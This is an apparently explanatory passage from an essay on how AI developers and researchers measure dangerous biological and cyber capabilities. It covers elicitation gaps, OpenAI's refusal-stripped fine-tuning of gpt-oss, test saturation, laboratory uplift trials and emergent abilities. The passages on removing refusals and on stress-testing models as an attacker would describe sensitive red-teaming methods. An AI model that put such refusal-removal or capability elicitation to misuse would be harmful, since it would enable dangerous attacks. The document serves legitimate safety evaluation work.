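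The gains were smaller on a second set of tests, which involved more complicated memory errors. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of these tasks had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 over 20 attempts with Naptime and 0.32 without. They also thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would much affect security researchers' daily work, because in real software the hard part is often knowing where to look. Meta's test had badly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do on these tasks, but its practical conclusion may still have been right in mid-2024.

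In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use Naptime to support the general claim that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much. If it fails, someone might still get it to succeed with a better scaffold or more training, and there is no principled way to tell when testers have found the best method. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a task might also learn what it lacks from material a user puts in the prompt. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed evaluation is not on its own strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI.

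Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can make an upper bound certain, but a failure can still be strong evidence if the test would probably have detected the ability. A score of 0.02 is weak evidence of inability if the model wasn't allowed to reason or use tools, but much stronger evidence if a skilled team spent a month trying to raise it with every tool they could think of. Lower bounds are limited too, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge, because solving a puzzle proves only that a model can solve that puzzle. We still need the proxy-task assumption to conclude anything about an attack.

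*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study by researchers at the AI Security Institute, examined how scores change when models can use more computing power on each task. It measured computing power in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Evaluations usually limit tokens, so a model may fail because it has run out. The researchers raised the limits to between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, let models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of memory, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

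All ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag challenges were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On a small set of very difficult mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on expert-level questions from many academic fields rose by a similar amount when the limit increased from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. But on a medical benchmark, an increase from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points, and scores on one software engineering benchmark barely changed when its already large limit nearly doubled. Testers therefore can't correct for the elicitation gap by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

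Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore understate a new model's ability by more than it understated an old one's, and make progress look slower than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how testers elicited the ability.

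Testing a model at many token budgets can also help show that it lacks an ability. One of the cyber tests was a simulated attack with 32 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model to attempt it, stopped improving well before it ran out of tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. This is better evidence than a single low score because it rules out a shortage of tokens as the reason for the failure, though a different scaffold might have taken the model further.

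The researchers counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks where they checked this. On the expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 without it. Such feedback usually comes much faster in attacks on software than in laboratory work, so these gains may not carry over to biology.

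### Doing better than the attackers

Testers need to get more out of a model than anyone who would misuse it could, but they don't need to find the best it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess the risk of misuse this way. A developer can test a version of the model that never refuses, train it on dangerous material, and spend more on computing than most criminals could, none of which is possible for an amateur who uses the model through a website.

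OpenAI tried to meet this standard in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, data on the dangerous subject and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at cyber attacks.

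The biology version improved substantially, mostly from removing refusals and from web browsing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the experts' estimated 20%. Testing only the released model would have measured its refusals rather than its knowledge. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

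The cyber version's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and none of the other methods the team tried added more than four percentage points. The model usually failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging its time or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work independently. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could perhaps afford that when searching published code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

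On average, the retrained model did no better than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High in biology or cyber. OpenAI released the model.

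This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released model would have been. The cyber results also suggest that the elicitation gap can be small when a developer has already trained a model intensively. But the reasoning depends on the earlier judgement about o3. If o3 was closer to High than OpenAI believed, so was gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also list methods they didn't try, including more elaborate scaffolds and larger training datasets.

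The last point matters because testers have to finish before the release date, while attackers can keep using published weights for as long as they like and benefit when someone invents another framework like Naptime. Attackers who steal the weights can do the same, which is why Barnett and Thiergart say that a safety case based on the developer's advantages also depends on the developer's security. When they wrote, experts believed that a determined government could steal the weights of a frontier model.

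Testers may also fail to outdo governments, which can have specialists and secret data that no AI company has. Barnett and Thiergart note that such attackers might have little use for a model less skilled than their own staff, unless it let them automate attacks on a scale that people could not manage. A more basic problem is that testers have to think of every route an attacker might take, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. So the reply works best for an amateur with access to a model whose weights are secure, in a scenario that testers have examined carefully, and it becomes weaker with each condition that isn't met.

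### When everyone passes

Frontier models now pass many of the biology tests they used to fail. A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

Developers have relied heavily on rule-out tests, which they choose because a model that fails one probably lacks the dangerous ability. A written exam about laboratory work suits this purpose, since a model that knows nothing about the work is unlikely to guide a novice through it. Passing the exam is much weaker evidence that a model could do so, because correct answers are only a small part of what the novice would need.

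Suppose, as before, that 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and that 180 of those 200 pass a rule-out test. When models in general are weak, none of the other 800 pass, and a model that fails has a 2.4% chance of having the ability. A few years later, 640 of the 800 models without the ability pass as well. A model that passes now has a 22% chance of having the ability, hardly different from the 20% we started with, and a model that fails has an 11% chance. Once every model passes, a pass leaves the chance at 20%.

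Tests of general ability saturate too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. By then, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. If a model can complete nearly every task in a set, testers can't tell whether its limit is tasks that would take a person 20 hours or 200.

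A test can also be too hard to be informative. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss and other models on simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. This supported the claim that none of them could carry out a complex attack alone, but it couldn't show which model was closest to doing so, or how close it was.

### From "we can rule it out" to "we cannot"

Anthropic ruled out serious biological risk for every model it released before May 2025. Its policy ties safeguards to a model's abilities, and its ASL-3 safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's most recent model until then, did not require these safeguards.

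Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to its next model, Claude Opus 4, without having determined whether the model had passed the threshold that requires them. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explained that because the model's relevant knowledge and skills had continued to improve, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic's policy allowed it to apply stricter safeguards than it was sure it needed, and to remove them later if further study showed that the model fell short of the threshold. The company could still rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, and the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4.

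OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it began treating ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology. The following month, it concluded that gpt-oss was below High. A company can rule out an ability in a weaker model even when it cannot do so for its best one.

People can easily mistake "we cannot rule it out" for "the model can do it". If a company requires the chance that a model has a dangerous ability to be below 1%, and its tests leave a 5% chance, it cannot rule the ability out, even though the odds are 19 to 1 that the model lacks it. A company might also become unable to rule something out because its tests have saturated or it has adopted a stricter standard, even if the new model is no more dangerous than the last. Anthropic's change in position with Opus 4 still matters, because the company attributed it to improvements in its models,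 and because people who had treated models' failures on the company's tests as evidence of safety could no longer do so for Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The company's models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but passing those tests isn't a strong argument that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. It says this uncertainty has weakened its case for asking governments and other companies to act.

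The same thing was happening outside biology. Earlier that month, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. A later section covers one of these assessments, a survey of Anthropic's staff.

For cyber attacks, the uncertainty was resolved in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named it the company's first model at that level. OpenAI began a limited release two days later and kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The finding may have come quickly partly because testers can watch a model attack a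 simulated network from start to finish, whereas nobody can safely do the equivalent with a biological weapon. However, reaching Critical, a level in a company's framework, does not show that a model can cause a catastrophe outside the test.

In biology, Anthropic's doubts now concern a more demanding threshold than in 2025, when the worry was that a model might help novices reproduce known weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In September, the company said that older models, including Opus 4, had been well below the level needed to help with dangerous biological research, but that it could not give the same assurance about its current ones, according to myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. This doesn't contradict what Anthropic said about Opus 4 in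 2025, because helping a working scientist with new research is much harder than helping a novice copy something known. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that recent models, such as Claude Fable 5, have stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological questions.

Developers are also writing harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI used in November. For one, the company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, which the model could not have memorised. It then asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Another test scored the model on inventing new methods in computational biology, and a third had it carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms.

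These tests are closer to research than an exam is, but OpenAI calls them exploratory, and 21 results is a small sample. If a model predicted 15 of them correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. A model that does well in a simulated laboratory might still be little help to a novice in a real one.

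## Experiments that give people a model and a task

Even a perfect test of a model would not show how much a person could achieve with it. Researchers study this with uplift trials, in which they randomly split people into two groups and give both groups the same task. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use a model. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able at the start, so a clear difference in their results probably comes from the model.

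The result of a trial depends on the participants as well as the model, because the participants have to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the advice.

### Plans on paper

Two early trials appeared in January 2024. In one, RAND, an American think tank, asked 36 people, a mix of experts, students and novices, to plan biological attacks. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Users of one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only group, and users of the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. The models were ordinary public versions, and their refusals hindered some participants.

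OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some people in each group a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher than biologists without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The differences in completeness scores were 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 points for students. OpenAI did not find the effect statistically significant, and described it as mild at most.

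Neither of these trials was large enough to be very reassuring, although people mostly took the results as reassurance, as Peppin and colleagues did later that year. Dividing 50 biologists into two groups leaves about 25 in each. If scores within a group typically vary by 2 points around the average, two groups of 25 have to differ by about 1.1 points before the gap counts as significant. A trial that size would usually fail to detect a real benefit of 0.88 points.

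The participants also only had to write plans, so the trials could not show whether anyone would have managed the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier trials of hands-on work and found only a few, all of which were short or had ten participants or fewer.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, about half of whom were studying biology. None had more than two weeks' experience with the main laboratory techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then assigned 77 people to a group with models and 76 to a group with only the internet.

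The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The only instructions they received were safety training and a statement of what to produce, so they had to work out which procedure to follow and which materials to request. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

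The experiment had five tasks, each relevant to making a virus. The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
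|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

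Cell culture came closest to a statistically significant difference. If models made no difference, a lead at least as large as the model group's would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and significant, with 80% of the model group succeeding compared with 63% of the other group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who kept attending were no longer a random selection, and comparing several tasks gives more chances of a fluke. Still, the model group finished cell culture about six days earlier.

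Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people completed each. The model group did better on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because someone who completes the early steps is more likely to reach the later ones. They still suggest that models helped people start the tasks and get further, even though they did not help more people finish.

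Between the second week and the eighth, participants in the model group came to think the models were helping them less, while those in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, although this could be partly because those who were struggling asked more questions.

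### Nine completions

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a little luck could have reversed the main result. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have led by six to five.

The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate between 1.6% and 17% for the model group. The result is therefore consistent with models either making novices much worse at the work or more than doubling the number who complete it.

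When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40% with them. The tasks turned out to be far harder than that for both groups. The result makes a rate near 40% very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models in these conditions, but the assumed increase from 19% to 40% is 2.1-fold, which lies inside the interval. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against the expected success rates than against the expected relative benefit from models.

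Hong and colleagues later calculated how often a trial like theirs would detect a real effect. If models doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have produced a significant result only 36% of the time. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have produced one 73% of the time.

These are detection rates, so we can use them as we did for a failed test of a model. Suppose someone initially thought models were equally likely to double the odds of success or to have no effect. A trial of a useless model comes out non-significant about 95% of the time, and a trial of one that doubles the odds does so 64% of the time. After a non-significant result, that person should still think there is about a 40% chance that models double the odds. For a tripling of the odds, the chance falls from 50% to about 22%. Both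 figures should be a little lower because the model group did slightly worse than the internet group.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI models as without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task without AI models, about 28% could complete it with them, though anything from 15% to 52% is plausible. The estimated probability that AI models help at all was 85.5%. For the core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32, even though the observed ratio was below 1, because the statistical model gave weight to the tasks on which the group with AI models did better.

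The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less confidence than the main measure. It also assumes that results from five tasks generalize to a typical one. Overall, the results suggest that mid-2025 models probably gave novices a modest benefit.

The participants' situation was easier than an actual attacker's in some ways and harder in others. They had a stocked laboratory and no need to hide. They never had to combine the tasks into one project, and Hong and colleagues had simplified the cloning. But they had only 156 hours, could not study at home, and could not ask an experienced person for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

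### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The trial was immediately cited in a dispute about tacit knowledge. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from mentors and by practice, which builds muscle and sensory memory that reading cannot supply. On this view, the novices failed because they lacked hands-on training, and a better chatbot would not have helped. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. Because models improve every few months, the second explanation implies that novices using newer models may succeed, whereas the first implies that they will still need hands-on training.

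The cloning task seemed to support Olvera's view. Participants first work at a computer, where they choose DNA fragments from a supplied set and a method for joining them, and then do the laboratory work. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to produce the right DNA. It looked as though nearly everyone who requested materials had a good plan, but about four in five of them could not carry it out.

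In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans showed in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that this was mistaken. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people whose requests had counted as correct had requested several fragments, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. When the researchers recounted using each person's last attempt, they found that 27 people had used the wrong fragments and another four had used the right fragments with the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, instead of 56.

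Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 ended with a plan that could not have worked however skilled they were, so their failures do not by themselves show that novices lack manual skill. Excluding these 31 people, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The conversations also showed that the models frequently gave wrong advice, and Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

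Lack of manual skill still explains part of the result, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed anyway. The 41% success rate in this group is probably too high an estimate for novices in general, because people who arrived at a good plan may have been more careful, and so better in the laboratory too. If the people with bad plans would have failed even with good ones, the success rate with good plans for all 60 would have been 20%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the people with bad plans would have done with good ones.

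Counting only the last attempt may also exaggerate the role of bad plans. Someone might have started with the right fragments, made a mistake in the hands-on work, blamed the plan and switched to the wrong fragments. The recount would classify the failure as a bad plan, although the original problem was the hands-on mistake.

The recount is also limited because it covers only the group with models. Measuring uplift requires a comparison with the internet group, which succeeded at cloning slightly more often. If people in that group chose the wrong fragments just as often, the models made little difference to novices' choices, and if they did so less often, the models made those choices worse. In either case, the models failed to help with a part of the task that required no laboratory skill.

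If all 60 people had received a good plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning instead of 12. That would have been 32% of the whole model group, a large improvement on the internet group's 18%. But only about 14 people in the model group managed virus production. At most 18% of the group could therefore have completed all three core tasks, unless more people had also managed virus production, perhaps with the time they saved on cloning.

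The cell culture results also count against the tacit-knowledge explanation. Experts had expected novices to find cell culture difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor and have to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half the internet group managed it without a mentor. The models also appeared to help most with this practical task and not at all with cloning, which depends more on planning. If a lack of hands-on skill were the main obstacle, we would expect roughly the opposite. Participants' comments about YouTube suggest that videos may have taught them some of the skill that text cannot, and repeated attempts over eight weeks may have taught them more of it.

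### What newer models get right

Rodriguez and colleagues also looked at how 2026 models handle the decisions that participants got wrong. The newer models no longer made several of the serious mistakes, and recommended the correct fragments and method. They also coped much better with badly written prompts, which novices often write. Rodriguez and colleagues think a future trial could therefore find more uplift.

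This is good evidence that one obstacle has become smaller, but nobody followed the new advice in a laboratory. A person who gets the right plan from a 2026 model still has to carry it out, and may misunderstand it or fail to give the model the information it needs.

Newer models also remain unreliable when the planning is harder. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether frontier models could design complete cloning experiments. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27% of the tasks that required a full procedure. When it failed, it usually came close but left out a check that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely make. It rarely failed because it lacked basic knowledge.

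These findings can both be true, because choosing from a small set of supplied fragments is much easier than designing an experiment from the beginning. The user's skill also matters. Given ten attempts at each task, Astra solved 36 of the 50 full procedures at least once. An expert might be able to pick out a correct attempt or repair one that was nearly right, but a novice might not know which of the ten to trust.

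### Why novices do better on written tests

On written tests, novices with models do far better than novices without them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

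The success rates behind that multiple are low. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without models and 17% with them. Those averages give a ratio of about 3.4, presumably different from the published figure because that figure is a statistical estimate across all eight sets. The benefit is still much clearer than in the laboratory trial, where the 95% interval for a typical task was consistent with no benefit.

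Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions about failed experiments, show the same pattern. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without help. Those models are newer than the ones the novices used, which accounts for some of the gap. But the best models already scored about 45% in 2025, so novices seem to have done much worse than their models could have done alone.

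A user may fail to get a correct answer from a model because they ask the wrong question or leave out a necessary detail. They may also get a correct answer but not believe it, or prefer a wrong one that sounds better. People who write test questions describe the problem in technical language, include the relevant facts, and know that an answer exists. But a novice looking at a dish of dying cells in a laboratory has to work out which details to mention. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why high test scores did not lead to successful experiments.

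Errors also matter more in long tasks than on tests. A model that is right nine times out of ten scores 90% on a test, but it would get ten decisions in a row right only about 35% of the time. Participants could start again after a failure, but they first had to work out which decision was wrong, which novices are bad at.

Laboratory evidence is also messy. When OpenAI introduced a new set of 100 routine laboratory problems in November 2026, it explained that everyday work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Existing tests rely on charts and images that scientists selected for publication, as OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out, so they may leave out these difficulties. Trained scientists seem to run into them too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by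 Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory than elsewhere.

Although written tests probably overstate what a beginner can do with a model, the laboratory trial may understate what a practised user could do. Four hours of training may not have been enough for people to learn to use the models well, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Someone who had worked with these models every day for a year might have got much more out of them.

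### A trial with no laboratory

If a lack of manual skill were all that held novices back, models should be far more useful for attacks on computers, which require no manual work. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested this for the UK AI Security Institute in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they gave 157 people cybersecurity challenges, including three simulated attacks to carry out from start to finish. Half had access to models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

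The results look similar to Active Site's. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without a model, and most of the estimated gains in completion rates were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical training. Novices gained most clearly on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think models gave novices some basic skills and enough motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every stage.

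So people can fail at long and difficult tasks even with a capable model and no laboratory work to do. But the models in this trial had their safeguards on, unlike those Active Site's participants used. Half of the participants with models met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured what ordinary users could get from these products, and someone who had bypassed the safeguards might have got more.

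A trial of this kind also provides little evidence about attacks that a model carries out by itself, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. For cyberattacks, tests of agents may soon matter more than trials of assisted people. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work, so trials with people remain the more direct evidence.

### Results that arrive late

Participants in Active Site's trial worked from June to August 2025. GPT-5 arrived when they had about 12 of their 39 sessions left, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived even later. When Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who cites the trial in late 2026 as evidence about current models is relying on tests of models more than a year old.

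A co-author of the trial explains in a post published by METR (2026) that a company usually has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while this trial took eight weeks to run and occupied a team of four for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, about as much as some of the leading written tests, and the co-author considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. The co-author proposes a new trial about every six months, so that companies can check in between whether their quicker tests still predict what people achieve. This would work only if a company can tighten the safeguards on a model after releasing it, which rules out models with published weights.

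Other parts of the experiment change along with the models. A RAND-led study that included Signature Science (2026), a company that designs uplift trials, interviewed 16 people who work on such trials. They reported that results are harder to interpret because models, users' skill and what counts as a normal alternative all change. An internet without AI is already an artificial comparison, and Active Site had to block search engines' AI summaries to create one. People also get better at using models, so a trial could find more uplift in 2027 than in 2025 even with the same model.

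Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, but there is some evidence from written work. As part of its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans. Those with models earned 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Assessors judged that even the best plans were not fully workable. Trained biologists already have many of the manual skills that novices lack, so a better plan may help them more. Nobody seems to have ever published a laboratory trial of trained people. According to the METR post, such trials would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

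A new trial of novices would start with a better estimate of how many succeed without help. If that rate is still about 6.6%, a trial with roughly 90 people in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points. Detecting a doubling of the rate with the same reliability would take about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site recruited.

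## Scaling studies on whether abilities appear suddenly

Tests and trials can only measure existing models. To judge what later models could do, we need to know how abilities change with scale, meaning the computing power, data and model size used in training. If abilities grow steadily, failures that get closer to success give some warning, but if they appear suddenly, one model can fail completely and its successor can succeed.

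Researchers often call sudden abilities emergent, but the word has other meanings too. In physics and biology, a property is emergent if a whole has it and the parts do not. A model's ability to translate is emergent in this sense, because none of the billions of numbers inside the model can translate anything, but knowing this doesn't help predict when the ability will appear. Two other meanings matter for prediction. An ability may be emergent because nobody trained the model for it, so testers may not think to look for it. Or it may be absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones, so testers can't predict it from the smaller models' scores.

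An unplanned ability can still grow gradually. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that language models became better at working as simple recommendation systems as they grew, though nobody had designed them for it. Unplanned abilities can also go unnoticed after release. A company adapted GPT-3 to run a fantasy role-playing game, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

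### Predictable averages and surprising abilities

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, whose 2023 warnings seemed to be in tension, both co-wrote Ganguli's 2022 paper. Both warnings can be right if, as the paper argues, large models are predictable on average but unpredictable in detail.

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. As developers increase computing power, data and model size together, the loss falls so regularly that they can roughly calculate the loss of a much larger model. But adding numbers or writing programs is a tiny part of predicting text, so a particular ability can change quickly while the average loss hardly changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

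Adding two three-digit numbers is a clear example of an ability that improved sharply as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got fewer than 1% of these sums right. The version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Scores also jumped on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would give 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

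*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which abilities seem to appear suddenly, and defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". One graph plots scores on a set of arithmetic problems against the computing power used in training. GPT-3's scores stay near zero while computing power grows by several orders of magnitude, then rise sharply at 13 billion weights. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model, follow the same pattern but rise only at 68 billion.

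So the size at which an ability appears can vary between models. On 14 other tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data. Even if a dangerous task now needs a model of a certain size, a smaller model could later be able to do it.

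Wei and colleagues also describe a failure that experts misread. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame and recommended trying a different one. But a version of PaLM trained with about eight times as much computing power succeeded without that change. This is only one case, and it is memorable because the failure didn't last. Even the largest models of 2022 did no better than chance on dozens of other tasks, and Wei and colleagues accept that some abilities may never emerge.

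### Twenty steps in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argues that apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. A sum with one wrong digit gets no marks, so a model that is getting more digits right may show no progress until it gets nearly all of them right. Scoring that gives partial credit would show steady improvement. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that larger models perform better, but that he knew of no evidence that they are more than the sum of their parts.

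If a model completes each of a task's n steps with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | All of 5 steps | All of 20 steps | All of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

On a 20-step task, improving a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 90% raises its chance of completing the whole task by 11 percentage points. An improvement from 95% to 99% looks smaller but raises that chance by 46 points. Someone who records only whether the model finished would see a long period of failure followed by a sudden rise, even if the model had improved steadily.

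Suppose three generations of a model complete 60%, 70% and 80% of the steps in a 20-step task. If testers have each model attempt the whole task 50 times, there is a slightly better than even chance that every attempt will fail. If they marked each step instead, they would see a gain of ten percentage points per generation. They might then reasonably guess that the next model will complete 90% of steps, and so the whole task 12% of the time.

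Real steps are rarely independent, and people can often repeat one that fails. If the model can detect a failed step and retry it once, per-step reliability of 80% rises to 96%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 1% to 44%. A scaffold that lets a model check its work can therefore produce a jump in the success rate without any change to the model.

### What the scoring argument settles

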